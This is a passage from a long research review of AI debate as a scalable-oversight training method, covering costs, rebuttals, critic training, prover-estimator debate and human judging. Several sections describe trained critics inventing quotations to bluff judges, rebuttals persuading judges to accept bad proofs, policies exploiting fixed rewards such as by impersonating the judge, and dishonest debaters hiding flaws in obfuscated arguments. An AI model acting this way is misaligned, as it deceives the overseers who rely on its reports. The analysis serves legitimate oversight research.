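Elasky and colleagues ran their experiments without any training. Full debate improved the judge's labels over consultancy by 14.0 points for the Gemini pair, 15.7 for the Claude pair and 14.0 for the larger Qwen pair. The changes for the gpt-oss pair (+1.4) and the smaller Qwen pair (−0.2) were too small to distinguish from zero.

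Each point is 0.01 of macro-F1, which is the average of the judge's F1 scores on right answers and on wrong ones. If 60.8% of answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378.

The researchers also stopped some debates after the critique to see what the rebuttals contributed. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added mathematics and published scores for eight combinations of models and tasks.

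| Debater and judge | Task | Answer only | Answer and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Maths | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
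| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Maths | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Maths | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Rebuttals never added more than 1.9 points, and in one case took away 5. Leaving them out removes 42% to 52% of the tokens, based on the counts given earlier for the five original pairs.

But these critics were free to agree with the proposer, and nobody had trained them to win. A commenter on the post objected that this was closer to a grader with extra steps than to adversarial debate. A proposer has little to rebut when most criticism is honest. Debate training rewards the critic for every vote against the answer, and a rebuttal is the proposer's only chance to expose a false objection. Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates without training for a similar reason.

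Kenton and colleagues did train with rebuttals, but in preliminary runs with their standard judge, adding a rebuttal as a third turn gave no advantage. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. With this judge, three-turn debate led to a more reliable judge and a more accurate proposer than two-turn debate, which did better than one-player training on both measures. The critic had learned to invent quotations and accuse the proposer of misreading the question, and with only two turns, these bluffs easily swayed the judge. After a rebuttal, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, although the rebuttals were also full of capital letters and accusations.

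Three-turn debate with the weakened judge nearly matched the accuracy of two-turn debate with the standard one, so a developer could use the money saved on judging to add a rebuttal. The standard judge's eight long votes came to about 32,000 tokens at the start of one-player training, while eight fifty-word votes come to roughly 500. If the rebuttal takes 4,200 tokens including private reasoning, the swap saves money unless a policy token costs more than about seven times as much as a judge token. But only a third of the training questions, instead of half, would then train the proposer's first answer. Kenton and colleagues also found that a less reliable judge slows training.

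In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment reported mixed results for rebuttals. It sampled many answers and selected those that did best with the judge, rather than training a proposer. Adding a rebuttal made the selected answers more accurate on programming problems and visual puzzles but less accurate on formal proofs. The proposer's win rate on the proofs still rose, which suggests that the rebuttals helped persuade the judge to accept bad proofs.

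### When the critic adds nothing

A developer could also leave out the critic for the gpt-oss and smaller Qwen pairs. Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

Neither condition held for these two pairs on programming problems. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed when it saw only the answer, but in only 16% when it also saw a critique. The judges in the other three pairs still did their own checking in at least 97% of cases after seeing a critique. Since both conditions held or failed together in all five pairs, we can't tell from this experiment which matters more.

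A useless critic can look useful if debate is compared only with consultancy. On mathematics with the gpt-oss pair, the judge scored 0.746 with full debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 with the answer alone. The consultant's extra speeches had made the judge too agreeable, and debate only reversed that effect. For a developer who would otherwise use direct RLAIF, the answer alone is the relevant baseline.

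Even where a critic helps, a better prompt or judge may achieve part of the same gain. For the larger Qwen pair on programming problems, the critique raised the score from 0.661 to 0.846. Without a critic, removing four sections of instructions from the judge's prompt, some of which told it to be sceptical, raised the score to 0.746, achieving 46% of the critic's gain. Keeping the original prompt but using the 122-billion-parameter model as judge raised it to 0.801, achieving 76% of the gain.

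The simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's score by 0.069, so it doesn't help every judge. A stronger judge isn't always available, because the model in training may already be the developer's strongest. Both changes are still worth testing before building a two-player training system.

### Training the critic

A frozen critic would remove much of what makes debate training slow. For two questions with four alternatives each, the policy writes 13 messages and learns from four answers when both players learn. With a frozen critic, the models write 16 messages and the policy learns from eight answers, about 1.6 times as many answers per message. The developer might also be able to restore the learning rate that Kenton and colleagues cut. The frozen critic needs its own copy of the weights, but takes far less memory than a second model in training.

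Arcadia Alignment found that the critic might not need training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers and 50 critiques of each answer. The judge, Qwen3.6-35B, gave a one-word verdict, and the score was the probability it assigned to "yes" relative to "no".

The researchers then used best-of-n selection, which draws n answers at random from the pool, with replacement, and keeps the one with the highest score. If r is an answer's rank, counting up from the worst, then for 50 answers without ties:

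**probability of being selected = (r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ**

The top-ranked answer has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1, 18% when n is 10 and 33% when n is 20. Raising n therefore makes the answers the judge rewards more likely to be selected, somewhat as training would. The same procedure can strengthen the critic by keeping the critique that leads the judge to score the answer lowest.

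Adding a prompted critic generally made the selected answers more accurate. Strengthening the critic with best-of-10 selection made no further measurable difference on any of the three kinds of task. The method could easily have missed a small benefit, because stronger selection relies on fewer samples, which makes the estimates noisier.

Selection did help on five of the ten programming questions, where the stronger critiques tended to find an input on which a wrong program failed. For one wrong program, a weak critique left the proposer with a 59% chance of winning and a strong one reduced it to zero. The program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a small network. The critic chose a network of three points in a row, with the walk starting in the middle. It was right that the program's answer of 6 was wrong, but it gave the correct value as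 4 when it is 5.

A follow-up comment on the post reported that averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest one added little except on programming problems with rebuttals. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a second critique reduced the noise in an answer's reward. A developer might therefore do better to sample two or three critiques per answer than to train the critic, though nobody appears to have tried this in a training run.

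Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite about training. Their preliminary runs with frozen critics did about as well as one-player RLAIF or worse, and they take this to mean that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. They report the result in one sentence, without figures or the names of the critic models.

The two findings conflict on whether an untrained critic is better than none, possibly because the amount of optimisation differs. Selecting from 50 answers is much weaker optimisation than a full training run, and it handles each question separately, so it can't discover a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge. A trained proposer can discover such a trick, and it might learn to beat a critic that never adapts. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues predict that a strongly optimised policy will eventually exploit any fixed source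 of reward unless something is added to prevent it.

The critic's instructions may matter just as much. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critic to concede. In the Gemini runs, the default prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and the critic often conceded early in training. If the frozen critics had the same prompt, they may have kept conceding while the trained critic learned to attack. In that case, changing a few lines of the prompt might give the same benefit as training the critic.

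To find out, researchers could train a proposer in four ways:

- with no critic;
- with a frozen critic whose prompt forbids conceding;
- with a frozen critic taken from the end of an earlier debate run;
- with a critic that learns throughout.

All four runs would need the same judge, word limit and learning rate, and would have to continue well after the one-player run starts to decline. If the first frozen critic did as well as the learning one, the developer could skip critic training. If only the second frozen critic did, the developer would have to train a critic once but could then reuse it. If both helped at first and then failed, the critic would have to keep adapting. A further run with a frozen critic and the full learning rate would show how much faster training could be.

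A compromise that would use less compute is to freeze the critic partway through training. In the Gemini runs, the critic stopped improving after roughly a quarter of training, well before the proposer did. Freezing it then would leave the rest of the run for training the proposer. But the proposer could learn to exploit a fixed critic, so the developer would have to watch for a decline late in training.

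### Shorter turns

In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, which had no word limit, the critic dominated because the judge favoured length. Accuracy then collapsed, according to the team's blog post. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented this. The prompt stated the limit, and the reward fell in proportion to the number of words over it.

At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, though the proposer stayed accurate. The limit also restricts honest criticism. In fifty words, a critic can point to a wrong line of algebra, but it may not manage to explain a subtle error clearly enough for a weaker judge to follow. The problem is likely to be worse for long work, such as a coding agent's transcript with millions of tokens. Kenton and colleagues want a less restrictive way to balance the game.

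The word limit saves very little compute because it doesn't cover private reasoning. Cutting the reasoning would save more but could ruin the critique. When Arcadia Alignment turned off private reasoning to save money, its critic models often listed several supposed flaws and rejected them before finding a real one, which gave the judge good reason to distrust them.

In one test of one-player training, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to write its solution in numbered steps, each with a character limit, hoping that short steps would be easier to judge. The model's performance peaked lower than the ordinary baseline's and then declined faster, perhaps because the model put effort into formatting instead of mathematics.

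### Longer thinking by one model

A developer could skip the debate and use its tokens to let the proposer think for longer. Arcadia Alignment tested this by allowing the proposer as many thinking tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal had used together. Longer thinking improved the answers on all three kinds of task. Debate still did better on programming problems and visual puzzles, but it did worse on formal proofs, where a long chain of reasoning seemed to matter more than criticism.

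Giving the proposer extra thinking didn't protect the judge either. On two of the three kinds of task, stronger selection still raised the answers' scores while lowering their accuracy. Longer thinking may reduce the proposer's mistakes, but it doesn't help the judge spot the ones that remain.

The control matched the length of the text, not all the resources used in training. A debate also requires the judge to read more, and training a critic takes part of each batch. However, the finished model may have to keep up the longer thinking every time someone uses it, whereas the critic is needed only during training.

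Elasky and colleagues tried another use of the extra compute on programming problems. They replaced the critic with a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own answer. This was evidently no substitute for checking the first consultant's work, since it didn't measurably improve the judge's labels for the larger Qwen pair and lowered the score by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

In a different setting, debate has done less well. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), cited by Kenton and colleagues, found that models debating a reasoning problem did no better than a majority vote over the same number of responses. Those models were trying to answer the question together, without a weaker judge, so the result is only weak evidence about debate as a source of rewards. It does show how easily the benefit of extra samples can be mistaken for a benefit of debating.

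### Screening designs before training

Arcadia Alignment developed its search mainly to reject bad debate formats before training on them. It considers a good search result necessary but not sufficient for success in training.

The search builds a tree. Each of the 50 answers gets 50 critiques, and each critique gets 20 rebuttals:

**calls per question = 50 + (50 × 50) + (50 × 50 × 20) = 52,550**

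This cost about $500 per question for the debaters and $3 for the judge. The rebuttals account for 95% of the calls, so stopping at the critique would reduce the cost to about $25 if every call cost the same. A fourth turn with 20 alternatives would add another million calls and about $9,500. The cost multiplies with every turn because each new message has to branch from every message before it. A training run avoids this by following only a few of the possible debates.

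The low judging cost also depends on the judge giving one-word verdicts. If it wrote 32,000 tokens on each of the 50,000 complete debates, it would write 1.6 billion tokens per question, which would cost $640 at the small-model price used earlier.

At $503 each, the study's 28 main questions would cost about $14,000. The Qwen project's estimate for a 100-step training run, excluding the judge, was $250, or about $1,000 at later prices. Twelve such runs would cost $3,000 to $12,000, so searching a tree with Claude wouldn't save money for a team that could train a small open model instead. Tree search makes more sense for models that outside researchers can't train, and one tree can be reused to study many combinations of weak and strong players.

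A much cheaper check is to test the two conditions that Elasky and colleagues identified, namely that the critic classifies answers better than the judge and that the judge checks what the critic says. At their prices for the Gemini pair, running 120 puzzles with and without a critique would cost about $23. The check requires some questions with known answers, and the results apply only to the models before training, since a critic that is honest at that point may be bluffing after a few hundred updates.

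### Debating only some answers

If a debate takes r times as much compute or time as a one-player episode, and the developer holds debates on a fraction q of the questions, the average episode takes 1 + q(r − 1) times as much as a one-player episode. Debating a quarter of the questions reduces a ratio of 4.3 to about 1.8, and a ratio of 1.3 to about 1.1.

Choosing which quarter of the questions to debate is difficult. Liu and colleagues build debates only from questions on which the model's sampled answers disagree, which a developer can check without known solutions. When the answers agree, they may still be wrong, but the proposer has little to learn about which one to prefer. Skipping those questions would be safer than scoring them without a critic, because the scores would mostly reflect which explanation was more persuasive.

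Holding a debate only when the judge seems unsure would be riskier. A judge that the policy has learned to fool may seem sure, so the worst cases would never reach the critic. Choosing which questions to debate at random avoids this. The proposer wouldn't know which answers would face a critic, so it would have to prepare every answer for criticism. No published debate training run appears to have tested either rule.

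A developer could also run a limited number of debates and train a reward model to predict the verdicts. Labelling 33,000 answers, the number of prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, would cost about $4,300 at the Gemini pair's price of $0.13 for a critique and one verdict. Debating every episode at the same price would cost $6,700 for a small run of 51,200 episodes, so the saving there is modest. It would cost nearly $700,000 for the 5.3 million episodes that DeepSeek-R1-Zero used.

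The closest work that Kenton and colleagues cite is by Lang, Huang and Li (2025), who fine-tuned a weak supervisor on data from strong debaters. They didn't test whether a reward model trained on verdicts would stay reliable during long reinforcement learning. Such a model would have been trained only on flaws that critics had found in earlier answers. As the policy changed, its answers could contain new kinds of flaws, with no critic to point them out. The developer would have to keep holding debates on recent answers and retraining the reward model, and the saving would depend on how often this was done.

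## How do debater effort and human judgements grow as tasks get harder?

In theory, each debate can require only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the full argument is. The debaters' work still grows with the length of the argument, and for fragile arguments the number of debates needed can grow exponentially. In practice, the amount of human work depends mostly on whether people judge every debate or only enough to train a model judge.

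### One path through the tree

Irving and colleagues expected debate to scale because the judge follows a single line of argument. Suppose a claim rests on b smaller claims, each of those rests on b more, and so on for d levels. The full argument then ends in b^d claims that are simple enough to check directly. At each level, the debaters pick one claim to pursue, so they reach one simple claim after d steps.

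With b = 3 and d = 10, the full argument ends in 3^10 = 59,049 simple claims, but the judge follows ten steps and checks one claim. An eleventh level would triple the number of claims to 177,147 but add only one step to the debate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that proposes a large change to a program. A critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The model traces the function to defend it, and the critic then disputes a single call to a software library. They end up disagreeing only about which version of the library is installed, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

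The 2018 paper makes this precise with complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows. A judge working alone can answer questions that take polynomial time, where the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. A judge who sees a proposed answer can also confirm answers that would have been too hard to find, which corresponds to ordinary reinforcement learning. Each further turn of debate extends the range of questions the judge can settle. With a polynomial number of turns, that range includes every question in the class PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time.

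The proof assumes that both players have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues' example of counting prime numbers shows how much of the players' work this assumption can leave out. The proposer states how many primes there are up to 2^n and how many lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for one half must be wrong too, and the critic says which. They keep halving the range until one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For n = 20, this takes 20 halvings and one check, instead of about a million checks.

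To choose the right half, however, the critic has to know how many primes it contains. The best counting algorithm the paper cites takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, or about 1,000 for n = 20. When n rises from 20 to 100, the judge follows five times as many halvings, but the players do about a trillion times as much work.

The tree of 59,049 claims has the same problem. If one claim is false and the critic has no shortcut for finding it, the critic may have to check nearly all of them before it can choose the right branch. If it guesses at every level instead, it finds the false claim in one debate out of 59,049, and the wrong answer wins the rest.

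### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, looked for rules under which an honest player could win with a realistic amount of compute. They describe a task as a procedure of T steps, some of which call for human judgement. The simplest version of their game works as follows:

1. The proposer carries out the whole procedure and writes down every step.
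2. The critic carries it out too and names a step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge reads only the parts of the transcript that this step depends on, and checks the step.

For a procedure of T steps, the honest player does O(T log T) work, so doubling the number of steps slightly more than doubles the work. The logarithm comes from keeping track of positions in the transcript. The number of human judgements stays constant because the judge checks only one step, however long the transcript is. The honest player wins even against a dishonest player with unlimited compute.

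This version lets the players and judge question separate copies of each model, which can't adjust their answers to fit the rest of the debate. Without these copies, the players can narrow the dispute by repeatedly halving it, as in the prime-counting game, which takes 16 halvings for a procedure of 59,049 steps. The judge still needs only a constant number of human judgements, but has to read a full description of the procedure's state after each halving.

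People don't always agree with each other or with themselves, so the paper also has a version for noisy judgement:

1. At each step that needs human judgement, the proposer states the probability that a person would say yes.
2. Each player supplies a random number. Together, the numbers and the stated probability determine which answer the procedure continues with, so neither player can fix the result.
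3. The critic can stop the debate at any step to dispute the probability.
4. If it does, the judge collects many human answers to that one question, and the proposer loses if the stated probability was too far off.
5. If the critic never stops the debate, the result of the procedure stands.

In the paper's example, a model acting as the proposer reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and gives a 75% probability that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If the critic disputes this, human raters review only that study. The proposer wins if close to 75% of them find a clear flaw.

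The number of human answers in this version is O(K²), where K measures how sensitive the procedure is to small errors. If every probability changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result changes by at most K points. K doesn't have to grow with the number of steps in the task, T, but it can be as large as T. The saving disappears once K reaches the square root of T, which is 243 for a task of 59,049 steps.

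"Constant" describes how the number grows and doesn't mean that it is small. The published protocol collects

**human answers = 192 × (150K)² × ln 100**

when the critic disputes a step that needs human judgement. For K = 1, this comes to about 20 million answers to a single question. The formula serves a proof, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the constants in their computer-checked version instead, which are different. But the test would be demanding even with a less cautious formula. The judge has to detect an error of 1/600 in the stated probability, and measuring a probability that precisely at two standard errors can take about 360,000 answers.

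A task of 59,049 steps would take less work without the debate. One person could answer each question as it came up, making at most 59,049 judgements. By the paper's definition, the result would then be right more than two-thirds of the time, whereas the debate guarantees the honest player a win only 60% of the time. By the noise formula given earlier, a judge that is wrong in 40% of verdicts needs 25 times as many training episodes as a perfect one. Repeating each debate and taking the majority verdict would lower the error rate.

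The guarantee also depends on the models being able to write out a complete argument that a person could check step by step, given enough time, and to predict human judgement accurately at every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions.

In their account, only the judge asks real people questions. The players also need to know what a person would say at each step, but they rely on their own predictions, learned in pretraining or during the debates. A debate therefore needs as many human judgements as the judge asks questions, no matter how much reasoning the players do. To train a model to draft contracts, for example, people could check a few sentences per contract instead of reading each one in full.

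This is the amount per debate, and the theorems don't limit how many debates training takes. Even with one human judgement per debate, 100 steps of the Qwen project would take 51,200 judgements.

### Flaws that neither player can find

Doubly-efficient debate requires the players to write out the whole argument, which rules out the exponentially large arguments that made the 2018 result attractive. Without that requirement, a dishonest player can hide a flaw where nobody can find it. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020), after testing debate with human players and judges on physics questions.

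One example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is known not to be prime but whose factors are unknown. A dishonest player claims that the number has no prime factors and supports this with two claims, that there is no factor below some number X and none above it. One of these must be false. The honest player can prove with little computation that factors exist, but it can't say which claim is false without making progress on finding them, which is intractable.

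In this case, a judge might notice that one argument depends on a much harder problem than the other. Barnes and Christiano found that players could build less obvious versions for all the physics questions they studied. They also give a general recipe in formal logic. The dishonest player splits a false claim into two supporting claims, exactly one of which is false, chosen so that each is equally likely to be the false one. It then splits both in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. A judge checking claims at random would need to check 973 for a 95% chance of finding it.

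The honest player may also struggle to defend a true answer. Barnes and Christiano mapped two honest physics arguments and already had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. If a complete argument has 60 claims and the judge is independently 99% sure of each, the chance that all hold is 55%. The dishonest player can then truthfully say that it doesn't know where the error is, just as the honest player does about a false argument.

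Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may be able to verify arguments too long for an unaided person to check, but only if those arguments are small compared with the compute used in training. They add that a developer who can check every step doesn't need a complicated debate, because both players could write out their whole proofs and a model trained to imitate a human checker could check them.

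### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives the critic a task it can do without locating the flaw. They call the proposer the "prover" and the critic, which only outputs probabilities, the "estimator".

1. The proposer gives an answer, and the critic estimates how likely it is to be right.
2. The proposer breaks its claim into q smaller claims and says whether the critic's estimate was too high, too low or about right.
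3. The critic gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
4. The proposer gains if these probabilities imply that the earlier estimate was wrong in the direction it predicted, and loses if they imply the opposite.
5. The proposer picks one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats with that claim.
6. At the last level, human judgement decides whether the critic's estimate was right.

Suppose the proposer splits a false claim into three subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. The critic can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. The proposer gains only if it can point to a mistake in those probabilities, which it can't do without knowing where the flaw is. The critic can therefore defeat an obfuscated argument without locating the flaw, as long as its probabilities are accurate.

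The same suspicion can defeat a sound argument, so an honest proposer needs an argument that can withstand it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if an error of at most one percentage point in each smaller claim's probability changes the larger claim's probability by at most ρ points. For such an argument, the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows as ρ^d. In the original kind of debate, when the critic has to guess which claim to attack, it grows as q^d.

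In a tree with three branches and ten levels, the number of debates depends heavily on stability, as two examples show (ignoring constant factors). If a claim holds only when all three of its supporting claims do, ρ is 3, and the number of debates is on the order of 3^10 = 59,049, so the protocol saves nothing. If any two of the three are enough, and all three are true, ρ is 1.5, and the number falls to about 1.5^10, or 58. The protocol therefore suits arguments that draw on overlapping evidence much better than mathematical proofs, in which every step has to hold. For mathematical steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest proofs that a computer can check.

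The critic's work is the other overhead. The paper bounds the cost of one debate, counted in calls to a model like the proposer, at

**O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d³ ÷ η²)**

Here, n is the length of the question and η is the extra reward that a dishonest proposer might still gain. Each additional supporting claim multiplies the bound by more than eight, so the number of claims per level has to stay small. This conflicts with the need for overlapping evidence, which makes an argument stable.

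For the stable version of the example tree, guaranteeing that 95% of answers are right requires η to be about 0.0001. The bound then exceeds 100 trillion calls, before multiplying by the question's length, for an argument with only 59,049 simple claims. This is an upper limit, and a practical critic might need far fewer calls. But the advantage over checking every claim appears only for very large and very stable arguments, and the bound gives no useful estimate of how many calls a real debate would need.

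The theorem also doesn't show how to obtain such a critic, only that one of limited size exists. The proof builds the critic through a series of corrections that each require the true answers, so nobody could run the procedure on a task where those are unknown.

To win, an honest proposer must also know the right answer to every smaller claim the debate might reach and have at least one stable argument available. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects true answers along with false ones, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as the safer mistake. The figures here follow a July 2026 revision, which corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

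In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the original version to other researchers, and Barnes objected in the comments that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She said that it didn't solve the examples in her earlier post and that its definition of stability excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate. Irving agreed with her broader assessment and said that follow-up experiments since the original paper had been too weak to detect the problem. He also explained that the protocol assumes two players with similar knowledge. A much stronger proposer could find arguments that the critic couldn't defend against.

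Training by these rules would also mean more critic updates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several for every proposer update, because the theory treats the proposer as a leader to whom the critic responds. With five critic updates per proposer update, only a sixth of all updates would improve the answers, compared with about half in the two-turn Gemini runs. Freezing the critic to save compute would go against this advice.

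### A test with small models

Guan and Hou followed this recommendation in their unsuccessful test, updating the estimator five times for every prover update. The models debated questions about long passages, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 checked the final claims in place of a person.

The estimator trained directly on those checks, yet its accuracy stayed at about 0.6. The prover hardly changed. Its KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far its outputs had moved, stayed almost flat, and its average reward was mostly negative.

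The theorem predicts honest answers once the critic responds almost optimally to a proposer with knowledge of its subject and a stable argument. The models came nowhere near meeting these conditions, so the experiment can't show that the theorem is wrong. In a sample debate from a slightly larger model, the smaller claims had little to do with the ones they were supposed to support, and the estimator put every probability near 50%, even though it could read the passage. The experiment is better evidence that the game's rewards alone aren't enough for a 1-billion-parameter model to learn to play well within 100 iterations.

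Guan and Hou also trained models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The estimator's errors still fluctuated heavily and the prover's reward stayed near zero, which fits their view that scale is only part of the problem. However, the 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 iterations, or 48 minutes each, and used 200 gigabytes of GPU memory. Its prover would have received only 24 updates on the same schedule.

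They also kept the debates shallow to save tokens and didn't build any arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. The experiment therefore can't show whether the protocol defeats obfuscation, or how the resources it needs grow with depth. Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator to give accurate probabilities before the game begins and checking that the prover's smaller claims make sense, which would make a new run a fairer test.

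### What a human verdict costs

Neither a judged debate nor an RLHF comparison has a standard price, so suppose a person reads 240 words a minute, takes another minute to decide and earns $20 an hour. Comparing two 300-word answers would take 3.5 minutes and cost $1.17. Judging a debate with a 300-word answer, a 150-word critique and a 150-word rebuttal would take the same time and cost the same, because the debate is also 600 words long.

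A debate verdict therefore doesn't necessarily take longer than a comparison label, but it does if the judge has to work through a disputed step or the debate has many turns. A debate of ten 150-word turns would take a little over seven minutes to judge. That is still far less than the 984 hours one person would need to check the full tree of 59,049 claims at a minute per claim.

Inexpensive human judgements may also be poor. Barnes and Christiano got low-quality judgements from workers on Positly, a recruitment platform, partly because the workers were inattentive or reasoned poorly. They introduced a screening test that accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly. Candidates also had to get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debates would still be hard for them to judge. Each rejected candidate adds to the cost of collecting judgements.

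More accurate judges can be worth higher pay because fewer verdicts are needed. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found that people judging debates between human experts were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy. If errors are random, the noise formula implies that consultancy would need twice as many verdicts to provide the same training signal. The better half of the judges were right in at least 90% of the human debates. Judges with 90% accuracy would need 28% fewer verdicts than the average judge, which would justify paying them up to 38% more per verdict. However, some of that better half may have been lucky.

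Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared with AI players. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies, which wasn't a significant difference. The players were 2023 models that hadn't been trained to debate, and Michael and colleagues noted that the models argued poorly for wrong answers.

The study also measured how much the judges learned from each round. Human debates provided the most information, at 0.09 bits per round. Deciding between two equally likely answers takes one bit, so at that rate a judge would need about 11 rounds to become certain. The judges' scores included a penalty for each turn they used, and in AI debates and both kinds of consultancy, the average judge would have scored better by tossing a coin at the start. The researchers chose this penalty, but a developer who pays judges by the hour faces a similar trade-off between accuracy and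 time.

### Judging every debate or training a judge

Human work grows with the length of training if people judge every episode. If they only label debates for a model judge to learn from, the work depends on how many examples it takes to train that judge. The table applies the assumed 3.5 minutes and $20 an hour to the numbers of verdicts, prompts and episodes given earlier.

| Use of human judgement | Judgements | Hours | Cost |
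|---|---|---|---|
| Labels to train a debate judge, as many as Arnesen and colleagues used | 1,611 | 94 | $1,900 |
| One comparison for each of InstructGPT's reward-model prompts | 33,000 | 1,925 | $38,500 |
| Every debate in a 100-step run of the Qwen project | 51,200 | 2,987 | $59,700 |
| Every episode in a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's | 5.3 million | 309,000 | $6.2 million |

In the third row, the human judges would cost about 240 times the original $250 estimate for the players' compute. They would also slow training, because 100 people judging at once would need about 20 minutes to judge the 512 debates in each step.

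Recruiting enough judges could also be difficult. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people recruited through the online platform Prolific judged claims about COVID-19, completing an average of 8.8 debates each. At that rate, 51,200 debates would take about 5,800 people. The researchers were left with 448 debates and 448 consultancies after filtering the completed sessions for quality, so a developer would probably have to pay for some unusable verdicts as well.

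A learned predictor of human verdicts would relieve this shortage. Irving and colleagues expected theirs to need less training data than the players, because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Arnesen and colleagues' experiment fits this plan. They trained a judge on 1,611 human verdicts, and it then produced about 20,000 verdicts. But like the reward model discussed earlier, such a judge may need new labels as the players change.

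People can check a model judge by ruling on a random sample of the debates it judges. If they agree with it about 90% of the time, 900 debates are enough to measure the agreement rate to within two percentage points. Ten such checks during a run would take 9,000 human verdicts, or about $10,500 at the assumed rate. That is less than a fifth of the cost of having people judge every debate in the Qwen run, and the number of verdicts per check wouldn't grow with the length of training. The sample could still miss a trick that the policy has only begun to use.

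Neither approach corrects mistakes people make consistently, and a judge trained on human verdicts is likely to learn those mistakes. In the COVID-19 study, debate helped judges with mainstream views the most, so the choice of judges affects what the policy learns to say. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post suggested that if judges always find negative-sounding claims improbable, the proposer could win by choosing its wording. Irving replied that some protocols may withstand certain kinds of systematic error, but that a biased judge can make the result unsafe even if the debate works perfectly.

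## How much does the overhead add to the whole cost of a model?

If debate training took four times as much compute as ordinary reinforcement learning, it would have added about 5% to the total compute for InstructGPT in 2022. For a model with half its compute in reinforcement learning, using debate for all of that training would add 150% to the total, and using it for a tenth would add 15%.

### From one stage to the whole model

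Set the cost of a model without debate to 1, and let s be the share that goes to reinforcement learning. The developer runs a fraction f of that reinforcement learning as debate, which multiplies its cost by the overhead ratio k. The new total is (1 − s) + s(1 − f) + s × f × k. Subtracting the original 1 gives:

**added share of total cost = s × f × (k − 1)**

| Share of cost in reinforcement learning (s) | Fraction run as debate (f) | Added if k = 1.3 | Added if k = 4 | Added if k = 9.2 |
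|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 0.6% | 6% | 16% |
| 50% | 100% | 15% | 150% | 410% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.5% | 15% | 41% |

The token estimate for the Qwen project is a ratio close to 4 before judging. It falls to about 1.3 with a judge that votes eight times at length. The most pessimistic estimate for the Gemini runs, which includes extra training steps, is 9.2.

The fraction f matters as much as s, and no developer appears to publish it. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning relied on human preferences, so debate could have replaced nearly all of it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes today's standard pipeline as using rewards that a program can verify. Debate would add little on those tasks, so reinforcement learning may have grown mostly in areas where nobody would use debate. If s is 50% and k is 4, a developer who wants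 to add no more than 10% to the total can use debate for up to about 7% of the reinforcement learning.

### How large reinforcement learning has become

OpenAI reported that training InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining. Papermap, a site that summarises research papers, lists 60 petaflop/s-days for reinforcement learning on the largest version, 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. That makes s about 1.6%.

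The share was even smaller for DeepSeek-V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), all post-training took 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 0.2%. But this leaves out the reinforcement learning used to train DeepSeek's R1 models, whose reasoning was distilled into V3.

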